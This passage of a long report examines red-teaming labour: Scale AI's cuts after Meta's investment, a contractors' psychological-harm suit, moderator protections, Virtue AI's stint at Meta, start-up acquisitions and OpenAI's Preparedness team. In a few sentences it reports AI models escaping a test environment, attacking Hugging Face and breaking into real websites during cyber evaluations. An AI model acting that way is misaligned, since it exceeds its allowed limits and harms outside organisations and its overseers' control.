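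Ren and colleagues rely mainly on this one woman for the account, so it may describe a single bad workplace, but few other sources link distress to people leaving red teaming. They don't count the departures or report everyone's reasons, so the link could be weaker than it looks. Still, the managers seem to have believed that distress was making people leave, and they responded by moving the work to people they expected to put up with it.

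### The psychological-harm suit

On 17 January 2025, six contract workers sued Scale AI, Outlier and Smart Ecosystem in federal court in northern California over their exposure to unsettling content (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit*). In the case, Schuster v. Scale AI, they say the work gave them nightmares, insomnia, depression, anxiety and PTSD, and damaged their relationships. They seek to represent thousands of other independent contractors who handled similar material.

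Workforce Bulletin lists two legal claims, negligence and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. The negligence claim is that the companies failed to take reasonable precautions, such as warnings, technical safeguards and confidential counselling. Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content* says the workers also accuse Scale of violating federal worker safety laws. Both descriptions could be right, because the Unfair Competition Law lets people sue over business practices that break other laws.

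Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that training models to prevent abusive content was critical to safe AI. He acknowledged that some projects involved sensitive material but said that Scale didn't take on any that might include child sexual abuse material. His denial answers only part of the workers' complaint, which is about exposure to content about child abuse, a broader category. A written scenario about abusing a child can be very upsetting even if it isn't child sexual abuse material.

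The outcome of the suit is unclear, and no published account reports a judgment or settlement. An undated Workforce Bulletin post treats the suit as still before the court. Clarkson Law Firm, which filed it, now lists only its two wage suits on its page for AI workers. The case may have ended or gone to arbitration, or the page may simply be about wages.

Scale's $12.5 million settlement is in the wage suit and is not compensation for trauma. King & Siegel describe the psychological-harm suit as separate. The court held a final approval hearing for the wage settlement on 30 October 2026, but the judge had not ruled by 17 November, according to Infobae.

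Courthouse News reports that a woman in Nevada who moderated TikTok videos for the outsourcing company Telus sued TikTok over the psychological risks of the work. Her contract with Telus required her to take disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case. TikTok relied on that contract, and the judge sent her claims to arbitration. A lab could make the same argument against a red teamer who works for it through a vendor.

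### Which protections have evidence behind them?

Researchers know more about moderators than about red teamers. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which, they write, "only 93.1%" had moderate to severe distress. The "only" makes me suspect a copying error, so I wouldn't rely on the percentage. The survey also found that moderators who saw distressing content more often had more lasting distress, which suggests that limiting exposure would help red teamers too.

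The results on support are mixed. Spence and others found that moderators who talked to colleagues had lower distress, as did those whose employers made mental health services available. Using the services made no significant difference, but counselling may still help, since the people who go may be the most distressed to begin with. Some moderators told researchers they stayed away because they feared a counsellor would report them to their employer, and others because they worried about traumatising the counsellor.

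The table lists the main protections that Pendse et al. and Workforce Bulletin discuss. Neither source reports a trial of any of them with red teamers.

| Protection | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Talking to colleagues | Associated with lower distress among moderators |
| Mental health services | Availability associated with lower distress among moderators; use not significantly so |
| Smaller images, no sound | Moderators say it makes the work more bearable |
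| "De-roling" and debriefing, routines for stepping out of a character and discussing the experience | Used by actors; proposed for red teamers |
| More varied assignments | Recommended for social workers; proposed for red teamers |
| In-house staff who look out for distress | Used in some newsrooms; proposed for red teamers |
| Telling workers which problems their findings fixed | Moderators felt better when they knew their work had an effect; proposed for red teamers |
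| Warnings before hiring and a right to refuse disturbing content | Advised by employers' lawyers |

Some of these measures would be hard to transfer to red teaming. A moderator can mute a video, but someone testing a voice model has to listen to its output. De-roling is easy to try, and Pendse and colleagues suggest simple versions for remote workers, such as using a separate computer profile for the attacks. They also think better care could offset its cost, since prolonged stress can reduce the creativity that red teaming depends on, but they leave this as a question for future research.

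Employment terms limit how much any of this can help contractors without health insurance. Pendse and colleagues mention a content moderator who had to ask full-time staff for money to see her psychiatrist. They propose a professional body, modelled on the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, that could negotiate time for debriefing and help contractors get health insurance.

Talking to colleagues has some of the best evidence behind it and costs almost nothing, but platform contractors work alone at home and may never meet anyone else on their project. Confidentiality agreements discourage them from discussing the work with outsiders. Pendse and colleagues point out that these agreements may cover the attacks but not how the red teamer felt about them, so workers at different companies could perhaps support each other without breaking their contracts. But contractors who aren't sure what their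 agreement allows will probably say nothing.

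## What happened to Scale AI's red team after Meta's investment?

Scale AI, the San Francisco data-labour company that runs Outlier, dismissed twelve contractors from its red team in September 2025, three months after Meta bought nearly half of the company. Scale blamed the red teamers' performance. It had also cut contractors before the deal, and OpenAI gave other reasons for taking its business away, though the timing strongly suggests that Meta's investment was the cause. Scale's other cuts, before and after September, help to distinguish between these explanations.

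### Scale before the deal

Scale started in 2016 with large numbers of contractors who labelled text and images. It later added better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Its customers included Google, OpenAI and Meta. Mako's *מטא השקיעה בה מיליארדים*, a Hebrew-language article that draws on Bloomberg, reports that Scale had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and forecast $2 billion for 2025. To meet that forecast, Scale would have had to hire before the orders came in.

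Contractors' jobs at Scale were insecure before Meta invested. The cut of more than 1,000 contractors that Ettinger reported came in August 2024, ten months before the investment. Scale attributed it to a "shift in business strategy" and gave the contractors severance pay, and health cover until the end of the month, a few days later.

### June 2025: the investment and the clients' reaction

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing the company at about $29 billion. The shares carry no voting rights, according to Verdict's *Scale AI reduces workforce following Meta investment*. Meta also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its work on "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Jason Droege became Scale's interim chief executive.

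Meta's shares in Scale carried no votes, so Meta couldn't use them to make Scale close a team. But Wang stayed on Scale's board while running AI development at Meta, and Scale AI (2026) still listed him as chairman when it announced a new chief executive in July 2026. Rival labs therefore had reason to worry about what Scale's board could learn, whatever rules Scale had for keeping clients' work separate.

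Sacra's investment research report *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* lists what a lab shares with a company like Scale: outputs from unreleased models, safety data, the criteria it uses to grade answers, and its plans. A red team also learns which attacks work on the model. A lab that kept buying red teaming from Scale would have given a record of its model's weaknesses to a company about half owned by a competitor.

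OpenAI's public statements about its withdrawal from Scale are hard to reconcile. Right after the deal, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, signalled at a conference in Paris that OpenAI would remain a customer, saying it didn't want to "ice the ecosystem" whenever one company bought into another. About a week later, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI was phasing Scale out. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had concluded over the previous six to 12 months that Scale lacked the expertise it needed, and that Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data.

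Friar may not have known what the data team was doing, or she may have been trying to avoid embarrassing a supplier. Forbes had also reported that the reduction had been going on for months, which supports the spokesperson's account. Sacra, an outside firm, dates the start of the wind-down to shortly after the deal, but OpenAI knows when it changed its own orders. OpenAI also had a reason to prefer the earlier date, which made the decision look like ordinary purchasing and not a reaction to a rival.

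The evidence that Google withdrew is weaker. Metz repeats a Reuters report, based on unnamed people, that Google planned to cut ties with Scale. According to Sacra, Google had planned to spend about $200 million on Scale's services in 2025. That is a tenth of the revenue Scale expected for the year, or nearly a quarter of its 2024 revenue. Losing Google would have hurt Scale, but nobody has published how much of the money was for red teaming.

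### The exposed documents

A second reason to distrust Scale emerged the same month. Jackson (2025) reports in *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* that Scale had left private emails and confidential training materials for Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI in Google Docs without access restrictions, and that outsiders could edit some of the files. Two months earlier, Business Insider had reported on leaked red teaming instructions from Scale.

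These lapses make it harder to tell why clients left. A lab that left in late June may have been worried about Meta, or angry that Scale couldn't keep a document private. Meta continued to work closely with Scale even though its own materials were among the exposed files, but it wasn't a typical customer because it had just invested $14.3 billion in the company. OpenAI gave neither security nor Meta as its reason.

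*The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a post on the sociologist Antonio Casilli's blog, describes internal documents leaked in June. They suggested that Scale had hired in bulk, without proper vetting, for programmes it sold as the work of experts. The post is openly hostile to Scale, but if its account is right, it supports OpenAI's complaint that Scale didn't have enough expertise.

### July 2025: 200 employees and 500 contractors

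On 16 July Scale dismissed about 200 full-time employees, 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Jackson reports that Scale told the generative AI team not to come to the office and revoked the dismissed employees' badges and computer access before eight in the morning. The team prepared training data for chatbots such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Scale reorganised it from 16 small groups into five.

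In a message to staff quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Scale AI lays off 200 employees*, Droege wrote that "we ramped up our GenAI capacity too quickly over the past year". According to Mako, he also blamed too many layers of management, too much bureaucracy, confusion about the team's purpose, and changes in market demand. He hoped the new structure would win back customers who had slowed their work with Scale. Spokesperson Joe Osborne described the aim as "streamlining our data business to help us move faster", according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment*.

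Droege's two main explanations are hard to tell apart. Scale had hired for a year of very fast growth, and some of its largest customers then bought less. That headcount would have looked reasonable if Google had spent its $200 million. Droege's remark about winning customers back is the closest Scale came to admitting that losing them contributed to the cuts.

The full-time employees left on better terms than most contractors could expect. Scale paid them until mid-September, according to the San Francisco Chronicle (2025), about as long as the 60 days' notice for mass layoffs, so they were still being paid when the red teamers lost their jobs.

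Scale said it had plenty of money and planned to hire more people later in the year to serve large companies and governments. This suggests it was moving away from work for AI labs, which included red teaming.

### September 2025: the red team

In early September, Scale ended the assignments of twelve Red Team workers placed by HireArt and other staffing agencies. Business Insider first reported the terminations. Telecomlive's *‘Your assignment is terminated’*, a short digest of that report, gives the same number and reports that Scale told the workers by email.

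Scale gave performance as the reason. The workers told Business Insider that they had done little red teaming since the Meta deal and that Scale had reassigned them to general tasks. The team's former leader had already left for OpenAI.

Estimates of how much of the team Scale cut also differ. By one account the twelve were about half of it, which implies a team of about 24, but Scale called them "a small fraction". These could both be true if the workers counted only their own team of agency workers, while Scale counted everyone who did red teaming, including people who write attacks on Outlier, or some larger group of contractors. Unless Scale publishes the total, outsiders can't tell how much of its red-teaming capacity it lost.

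The former leader's move to OpenAI is weak evidence about the cause, because people often move between AI companies and OpenAI was a common destination. The departure may still have mattered to the contractors, because a team without an experienced leader has nobody to bring in new work or defend its budget. It also took some of Scale's red teaming knowledge to a lab that was ending its business with Scale.

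### October 2025: the Dallas generalists

Scale next closed the New Projects Organization, the chatbot-writing team whose severance terms Paul described. It ran the team from its Dallas office. Jagran, a Hindi-language news site summarising another Business Insider report, counts the closure as the third round of cuts since the investment.

A Scale spokesperson, Natalia Montalvo, called the team a small experimental on-site programme. She said it closed because the industry was moving towards expert data work in fields such as medicine, finance and robotics. She also said that many other contractors in Dallas were still working as before and that customers would notice no difference.

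HireArt notified the workers, and Scale offered them a route to Outlier, its own platform. The offer suggests that Scale still wanted some general work done. It seems likely that the company no longer wanted to pay for generalists to work in an office with an agency's benefits when freelancers could do the remaining tasks.

### 2026: a red team centre, the Pentagon and another cut

Scale continued red teaming after Meta's investment. Scale AI's *Area Manager, Red Team*, an undated job advertisement that was online in August 2026, describes a "Red Team & Safety Center" in Southlake, Texas. Each area manager runs a group of about 30 to 45 contributors, including two to four "campaign leads", who test frontier models on site. The agency HireArt handles employment matters, and the manager works with it on timecards, benefits and leave.

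Scale was advertising for more than one area manager. Two full groups would total 60 to 90 people, well above the 24 or so implied by the workers' estimate for September 2025. The advertisement describes Scale's plans, so the centre may never have reached that size. It also doesn't name the clients, which might be labs, governments or companies that use AI. But it is good evidence that Scale still saw a market for human red teamers after dismissing some.

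Most of the new business Scale publicised was outside red teaming. The Pentagon gave Scale a $100 million contract in the month of the red team cut and raised its value to $500 million in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Under the contract, Scale helps the military sort through data and make decisions. Scale also signed up the oil company BP, the Mayo Clinic hospital group and the law firm Simpson Thacher. In August, Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, became Scale's permanent chief executive.

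Scale made another round of cuts in 2026, eliminating dozens of jobs in its frontier data team, which helps major AI companies improve their models. Mint, summarising Business Insider, quotes Osborne as saying that Scale was restructuring to "better serve the evolving needs of our AI lab and enterprise customers". He didn't mention Meta or red teaming. Mint also cites a Forbes report that Scale expected revenue of more than $1 billion for the year, which is higher than in 2024 but only about half of what it had once forecast for 2025.

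The table sets out the reasons that Scale gave for each cut.

| Date | Who lost work | Scale's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | More than 1,000 contractors | A change of business strategy |
| July 2025 | About 200 employees and 500 contractors | Hiring too quickly, and changes in demand |
| September 2025 | 12 Red Team contractors | Performance |
| October 2025 | More than a dozen generalist contractors in Dallas | The move to expert work |
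| 2026 | Dozens of employees in frontier data | Clients' changing needs |

Scale blamed the workers themselves for the September job cuts, but blamed its own planning or the market for the others.

### Did the red teamers perform badly?

Some of the twelve may have been poor at the job, and Scale was in the best position to know, but nobody has published reviews that would prove it. The later advertisement describes weekly feedback sessions, written assessments and improvement plans for red teamers in Southlake. If Scale had a similar system in September 2025, it should have records for each of the twelve, but it may have introduced the system afterwards.

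The main reason to doubt Scale's explanation is the number of people dismissed. Managers do sometimes dismiss several people for poor work on the same day, but it would be surprising if about half of a team deserved it at once. The explanation is much more believable if the twelve were a small part of the team, which is why the dispute about the team's size matters.

The workers' account also suggests that both sides could be right. Someone hired to trick models into dangerous answers may be slow or careless at rating ordinary ones. If Scale moved its red teamers to general tasks and measured them there, their scores could have been low because the red teaming work had run out. A company with too little work may also use performance to choose whom to dismiss. Performance would then explain why Scale picked these twelve people, but not why it needed fewer red teamers.

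### Did clients leave because of Meta?

The strongest evidence for this explanation is the workers' statement that red teaming had been scarce since the deal. The timing fits, and people on the team would notice when the tasks stopped arriving. But they had just lost their jobs, and they may have known little about which clients had left or why.

Mint reports that several longtime customers, including Meta's rivals, stopped doing business with Scale after the investment. Mako reports that clients were worried Meta would get access to their AI development. Brendan Foody of Mercor claimed a "huge influx of demand" from customers leaving Scale, although he had reason to exaggerate.

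The evidence connecting these departures to the red team is weak. None of the labs has publicly said that it stopped buying red teaming from Scale, and labs rarely name their red-teaming suppliers. OpenAI denied that fear of Meta was behind its decision. Even if Google left for that reason, it may have bought mostly other kinds of data. Meta itself could have used Scale's red team, but there is no public record of whether it did.

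Meta's investment is still the best single explanation for how quickly this happened. Droege was trying to win back customers within five weeks of the deal, and a change in the kind of data labs want would probably have taken longer to show up. But the exposed documents came to light in the same few weeks, so some of the departures that look like a reaction to Meta may have been caused by Scale's poor security.

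### Was the work already declining?

According to OpenAI, it began winding down its work with Scale sometime between about June and December 2024. If this is accurate, one of Scale's best-known clients was already leaving before Meta invested, and the deal at most sped up OpenAI's departure. The large contractor cut of August 2024 falls in the same period, though Scale explained it only vaguely and didn't mention OpenAI.

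OpenAI also said that Scale met only a small fraction of its needs. That describes how much OpenAI depended on Scale, but not how much work Scale lost. OpenAI bought a great deal of data, so even a small fraction of it could have been a large order for Scale, and losing that order could have left many contractors without work.

The evidence suggests that Scale as a whole was not declining before the deal. It was forecasting $2 billion in revenue as late as April 2025. Sacra estimates that it was already earning at a rate of $1.5 billion a year by the end of 2024, which is compatible with revenue of $870 million for that year if sales grew quickly in the last months. Either the forecast or the estimate could be too high.

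Red teaming may have been shrinking before the deal while other work grew. The workers said the shortage began after the deal, which is evidence against this, but a team can stay busy for months with orders from a client that has already decided to leave. Scale has never released records of the tasks its red team received each month in 2024 and 2025, which would settle the question.

### Did experts replace generalists?

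Scale used this explanation for the Dallas team in October, and it fits that team well. It is also consistent with what OpenAI wanted from its suppliers. Metz cites a person familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI turned to newer companies that could find specialists, including Mercor, as it built models that reason through problems and carry out tasks. Sacra lists safety and red teaming among the kinds of work for which labs now want smaller groups of verified experts.

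The explanation is less convincing for the red team. Writing attacks on a model takes more skill than most labelling, so one might expect a company moving towards skilled work to keep these people, unless it regarded them as generalists. Some probably were generalists, since HireArt's advertisement for red teamers describes an entry-level job. Scale didn't use this explanation in September, though it did a month later.

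The Southlake centre also fits this explanation poorly. Scale wanted managers with at least two years' experience in red teaming, content safety or a similar field, but it planned to assign contributors by "skill, availability, and project needs", which could mean either generalists or experts. The list of media that its red teamers work with, from text and video to the behaviour of AI agents, matches the list in HireArt's advertisement for a "generalist" red teamer at an unnamed company. If that company was Scale, it was still hiring generalists after it dismissed the twelve.

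## Have other red teams and AI contractors been cut in the same way?

Virtue AI, a start-up that had worked for several AI labs, is the closest public parallel to Scale's red team. Its founders joined Meta in June 2026, and Meta let them go by early October. Other red-teaming firms have been bought or have temporarily lost work, apparently without dismissals. Large dismissals are better documented in the related work of rating answers and labeling data. Most members of the labs' own safety teams are permanent staff, so comparing them with contractors can help show whether insecure contracts are to blame for the cuts.

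### Virtue AI's few months at Meta

Virtue AI made software for companies that use AI. Some of it automatically attacked a system before launch to find weaknesses, and some blocked dangerous requests and actions after launch. The firm also ran safety evaluations of models and agents with leading AI labs, according to 雷峰网's *为什么是 Virtue AI？*, a Chinese-language article about the team. Its past clients included Anthropic, OpenAI and NIST.

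雷峰网 reports that Meta used the firm's products for a time, then became interested in hiring the team behind them because it was developing personal agents that can act on a user's behalf. Other companies had also shown interest. Before accepting Meta's offer, the team considered whether it could stay together and keep its freedom to do research, and what it owed its existing customers.

In June 2026 Meta's main AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, hired Virtue AI's three co-founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and other members of their team. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) describes this as hiring a team without buying the whole company, which Meta had also done with the start-up Dreamer in March. Neither side disclosed the terms.

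Gold (2026) reports in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta ended the arrangement about four months after the team arrived. Her article appeared 99 days after Axios broke the news of the hiring, so the actual time may be a little shorter. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told her that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned" and, in her paraphrase, blamed clashing work styles. People Matters, a human resources publication that summarises her report, names all three co-founders among those who left.

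Meta's account is vague. Clashing work styles could mean a personal quarrel, or that the team wanted to test products more slowly and thoroughly than Meta's managers did. Meta didn't disclose how many people it let go, how much notice it gave them or whether it paid them severance. Stone said the division remained focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk, but he didn't say who would take over the team's work.

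As at Scale, a supplier that had worked for competing labs became closely tied to one of them, and people lost their jobs within a few months. Scale cited performance and Meta cited a poor fit, and neither company said it needed less testing.

However, Virtue AI's founders were in a better position than the Scale contractors. Song and Koyejo are professors at Berkeley and Stanford, so they have other jobs. The founders also chose Meta over other interested parties, while the Scale contractors had no say in Meta's investment. Less is known about Virtue AI's other staff, who may have given up jobs at a growing start-up for a few months at Meta.

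The deal probably also took a supplier off the market for the firm's other customers, whether or not Meta meant it to, because rival labs now had the same reason for caution as Scale's clients. Anthropic and OpenAI have not commented on this. The team's departure from Meta doesn't by itself reverse the loss, because someone would have to rebuild the business and win back its clients.

### Red-teaming start-ups with new owners

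Large security companies have been buying firms that test AI. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and Zscaler bought SPLX, one of the two firms whose attacks on GPT-5 appeared in VentureBeat. Check Point bought Lakera, known for Gandalf, a game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. In August 2026 Anaconda, which distributes data science software, bought Enkrypt AI, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). In November CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Dreadnode and Fiddler AI.

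These buyers mostly want the start-ups to serve customers that use AI, not the labs that develop it. CrowdStrike, for example, plans to expand Falcon, its main security platform, with testing before deployment, monitoring of AI agents and a way to shut agents down (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). No lab has publicly said that it lost a tester through one of these sales, but most of the start-ups earned their money from ordinary businesses, so they may have had little lab work to lose.

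The sale of Promptfoo is closer to the Scale case because the buyer was a lab. OpenAI announced the purchase in March 2026. Promptfoo makes tools that developers use to attack and compare AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI’s Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* describes a firm with more than 20 employees that had raised $23 million since its founding in July 2024. Its last funding round valued it at about $85.5 million, but neither company disclosed the sale price.

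Promptfoo's staff are to join OpenAI, which is buying the company, rather than lose their jobs. OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and would keep developing the open-source tools. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, also promised to keep serving existing users. Promptfoo had 130,000 developers active each month and customers at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500.

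OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, a tool that developers use to compare OpenAI's models with those of Anthropic and Google (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security*, 2026). This is an obvious conflict of interest, but Promptfoo's customers have less reason to leave than Scale's clients had after Meta took its stake. Promptfoo's code is open source, so anyone can inspect it for signs of bias and run it without handing the results to OpenAI, protections that Scale's clients did not have.

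A lab has even less to fear if a security company buys its supplier, because CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks don't compete with labs to develop large models. The more likely problem is that the new owner may gradually ask the start-up's best people to work on its own platform, and they may not be free when the lab next wants a model tested quickly. This would be harder to see, because nobody would be dismissed and newspapers would have nothing to report.

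### Irregular and the halt to outside cyber tests

In July 2026 Anthropic temporarily stopped external cyber evaluations of its models because of the break-ins that it blamed on a misunderstanding with Irregular. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described the halt and a pause in some of the company's riskier training.

Stopping was sensible, and a lab could hardly justify continuing such tests to protect a supplier's income. Giving notice would have defeated the purpose, which was to prevent another break-in. But the decision also shows how quickly outside testing can stop for reasons that have nothing to do with most of the testers. A halt to all external evaluations would affect firms that had made no mistakes.

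A few weeks without one client's orders is a minor problem for a company with salaried staff and several customers. A tester on an hourly contract would go unpaid for those weeks, just as if the job had ended, and might have found other work by the time testing resumed. Irregular hasn't announced any job losses, and there is no public record of whether other testers lost money.

Irregular didn't lose its place in the market either. One of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test, but OpenAI still published the firm's findings on GPT-6 Astra in September. The break-in seems to have damaged Irregular's relations with OpenAI less than Meta's investment damaged Scale's relations with its clients. One reason may be that OpenAI would have found Irregular's private tests hard to replace at short notice, while several companies could supply people to write prompts.

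### Dismissals in related work

The four groups below rated a model's answers, labelled data or wrote training material. They were not red teams, but they often worked for the same labs and under the same kinds of contract as red teamers. If data workers lose their jobs in the same way, the Scale red team may have been cut for reasons that had little to do with safety testing.

GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, supplied people who rated and improved the answers of Google's AI products. WIRED reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 of them the month before, in at least two rounds and without warning. One worker's notice referred to a "ramp-down" of the project. The workers had been in a dispute over pay and conditions. Two of them filed complaints of unfair dismissal with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects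 the right to organise.

Google replied that these raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors and that those companies were responsible for their conditions. Meta took the same position on Sama's workers in Kenya. GlobalLogic's documents suggested that it was using the raters' judgments to train an AI system that could do the rating. So it is unclear whether the work shrank, moved to software or went to more compliant workers.

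In November 2025, Mercor closed a Meta project called Musen, and thousands of people lost their places on it. Mercor then offered its contractors similar work at 24% lower pay. A vendor can cut contractors' pay by ending one project and reopening much the same work at a lower rate, even if the client still wants the work.

Sama's workers in Nairobi, who lost their jobs when Meta withdrew its business, were employees protected by Kenyan labour law. Kenya's Employment Act requires at least a month's notice of redundancy and severance pay of at least 15 days' wages for each full year of service. At the wage of the worker Arends calls Grace, the minimum severance would be roughly $115 per year of service. These protections are better than simply having a login cancelled, but the severance doesn't replace lost wages for long.

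xAI's annotators had no outside vendor between them and the lab. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had dismissed about 500 people, roughly a third of the team that trained its chatbot Grok. xAI emailed them on a Friday evening and cut off their access to its systems the same day. It promised to pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November. The company wanted fewer generalists and said it would expand its specialist "tutors" tenfold, in fields that included medicine, finance and safety.

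Scale gave much the same reason a month later for closing its Dallas team. The trend could help some red teamers, since xAI counted safety among the specialities it wanted. But it is bad for people vendors hire to write attacks without special knowledge, the job HireArt advertised as entry-level.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping control and attacking other companies. It also designed ways to contain these risks. Its work was the closest in-house equivalent to the capability testing that labs buy from firms such as Irregular, though it wasn't strictly a red team.

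On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI called the change "streamlining" before its planned sale of shares to the public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had asked employees to drop "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT.

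OpenAI denied this the next day. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) includes the same statement. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

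The two accounts differ less than they appear to, since OpenAI doesn't dispute that the work was divided by subject (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). They disagree about whether people who answer to separate leaders under one head of safety still form a team. OpenAI can say that the function still exists, and critics can say that no single group now sees all the risks together. Seeing the risks together matters for testing because a model that is only fairly good at both biology and hacking may be more dangerous than a specialist in either subject would conclude alone.

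The timing looked bad because a few weeks earlier OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was also leaving as OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice president. OpenAI had previously dissolved three other groups concerned with long-term risk or the company's mission, which Adnkronos' Italian report *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* lists as Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment.

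The evidence points to a reorganisation, though Engadget refers to "staff cuts". Constantin writes that nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since arriving from Anthropic in February, stayed to work on the implications of AI that can improve itself. The team fared much better than any of the contractors did.

OpenAI also probably did not single out safety. In the same period it closed its video app Sora, and its chief revenue officer announced her departure after less than a year. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares and had told staff to narrow their work, so it might have reorganised Preparedness even if it valued the team highly. But whatever the reason, the result is the same for an outsider who wants to know who at OpenAI is responsible for judging overall risk.

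### Do insecure contracts explain it?

Virtue AI's team is evidence that insecure contracts aren't the whole explanation. Its members were permanent Meta employees, though either side could end the employment at will. The founders were prominent researchers whom other companies had wanted, yet the arrangement ended within months.

Meta also cut permanent AI staff. In October 2025 it dismissed about 600 people from Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). Alexandr Wang, who had moved from Scale to run Meta's AI work, wrote to staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". The cuts spared TBD Lab, a new group with many of Meta's highly paid recent hires, so being new and well paid seems to have protected people better than having a permanent job.

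The other possible explanation is that companies cut safety testing in particular because it delays releases and earns nothing directly. If so, people who label data or rate answers for commercial products should be safer than red teamers. Sama, Mercor and xAI each dismissed hundreds or thousands of these workers, while Scale dismissed twelve people from its red team. Data work employs far more people, so these totals don't show which group is at greater risk, but they do show that a company can end hundreds of jobs by email without being hostile to safety.

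Contract status seems to matter more for what happens after a cut. OpenAI's specialists moved to other teams and kept their salaries. Scale gave its dismissed employees about two months' pay and offered its Dallas contractors four weeks' pay. A company also has to answer questions about an in-house reorganisation. OpenAI felt obliged to name the executive in charge of preparedness, but Scale has never had to say who runs its red team or how many people are on it.

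Skill complicates this comparison, because the people on OpenAI's team were senior specialists and many of Scale's red teamers were probably closer to beginners. A lab might find another role for an expert in biological weapons regardless of their contract. The best test would be a group of junior red teamers employed permanently by a lab, or a group of top experts hired through an agency, but no such group is known to have been cut. The closest case is Irregular, an outside firm with rare skills that kept its work with OpenAI after a serious mistake.

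Virtue AI's team also had rare skills and still lost its place. Such skills may protect a team only while it has several customers. Irregular still had OpenAI as a customer while Anthropic's tests were suspended. Virtue AI's founders had clients at several companies until they joined Meta, where their position depended on one employer's opinion of them.

### The cases compared

The table gives the stated reason in each case, which may not be the real one. For purchases, "notice" means any reported dismissals.

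| Case | Who decided | Stated reason | Notice | Where the work went |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Red teaming and safety testing** | | | | |
| Virtue AI's team at Meta, October 2026 | Meta | The arrangement "didn't work out" | Not disclosed | Unclear; Meta says its safety work continues |
| Promptfoo, March 2026 | Promptfoo and OpenAI | Better security testing for AI agents | No dismissals reported | OpenAI's Frontier platform; the open-source tools continue |
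| Dreadnode, November 2026 | Dreadnode and CrowdStrike | Adding tests before deployment to a security platform | No dismissals reported | CrowdStrike's Falcon platform |
| External cyber tests of Claude, July 2026 | Anthropic | Models had reached real organisations | Not disclosed | Suspended for a time |
| **Related work, not red teaming** | | | | |
| GlobalLogic's raters, August 2025 | GlobalLogic, on Google's project | Project winding down | None, according to workers | Unclear; possibly to software |
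| xAI's annotators, September 2025 | xAI | Fewer generalists, more specialists | Access ended the same day; pay until 30 November at the latest | Specialist tutors |
| Mercor's Musen project, November 2025 | Mercor, on Meta's project | The work was always temporary | Little or none | A similar project at lower pay |
| Sama in Nairobi, April 2026 | Sama, after Meta ended the engagement | Loss of Meta's work | At least a month under Kenyan law; actual notice unclear | Not disclosed |
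| **In-house teams** | | | | |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, October 2025 | Meta | Faster decisions | Length not disclosed | Smaller teams |
| OpenAI's Preparedness team, July 2026 | OpenAI | "Streamlining"; OpenAI denies disbanding the team | No job losses apparent | Senior staff in existing teams |

Ten cases are too few to estimate how often red teams are cut, and only one of them involves the dismissal of people hired for their skill at red teaming. They also aren't a fair sample, because reporters hear about mass dismissals from the people dismissed and about reorganisations at famous companies from unhappy insiders. Red teams that keep working don't make news, and a small vendor whose contract a lab doesn't renew has reason to keep quiet, since the news would frighten its other customers.

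Meta was involved in four of the ten cases. It employed Virtue AI's team and the 600 dismissed staff, and was the client behind Musen and Sama. It was also the investor in Scale. Some of the apparent general weakness of contract work may therefore come from Meta's repeated reorganisations of its AI division. GlobalLogic and xAI also dismissed workers, but neither case involved a red team.

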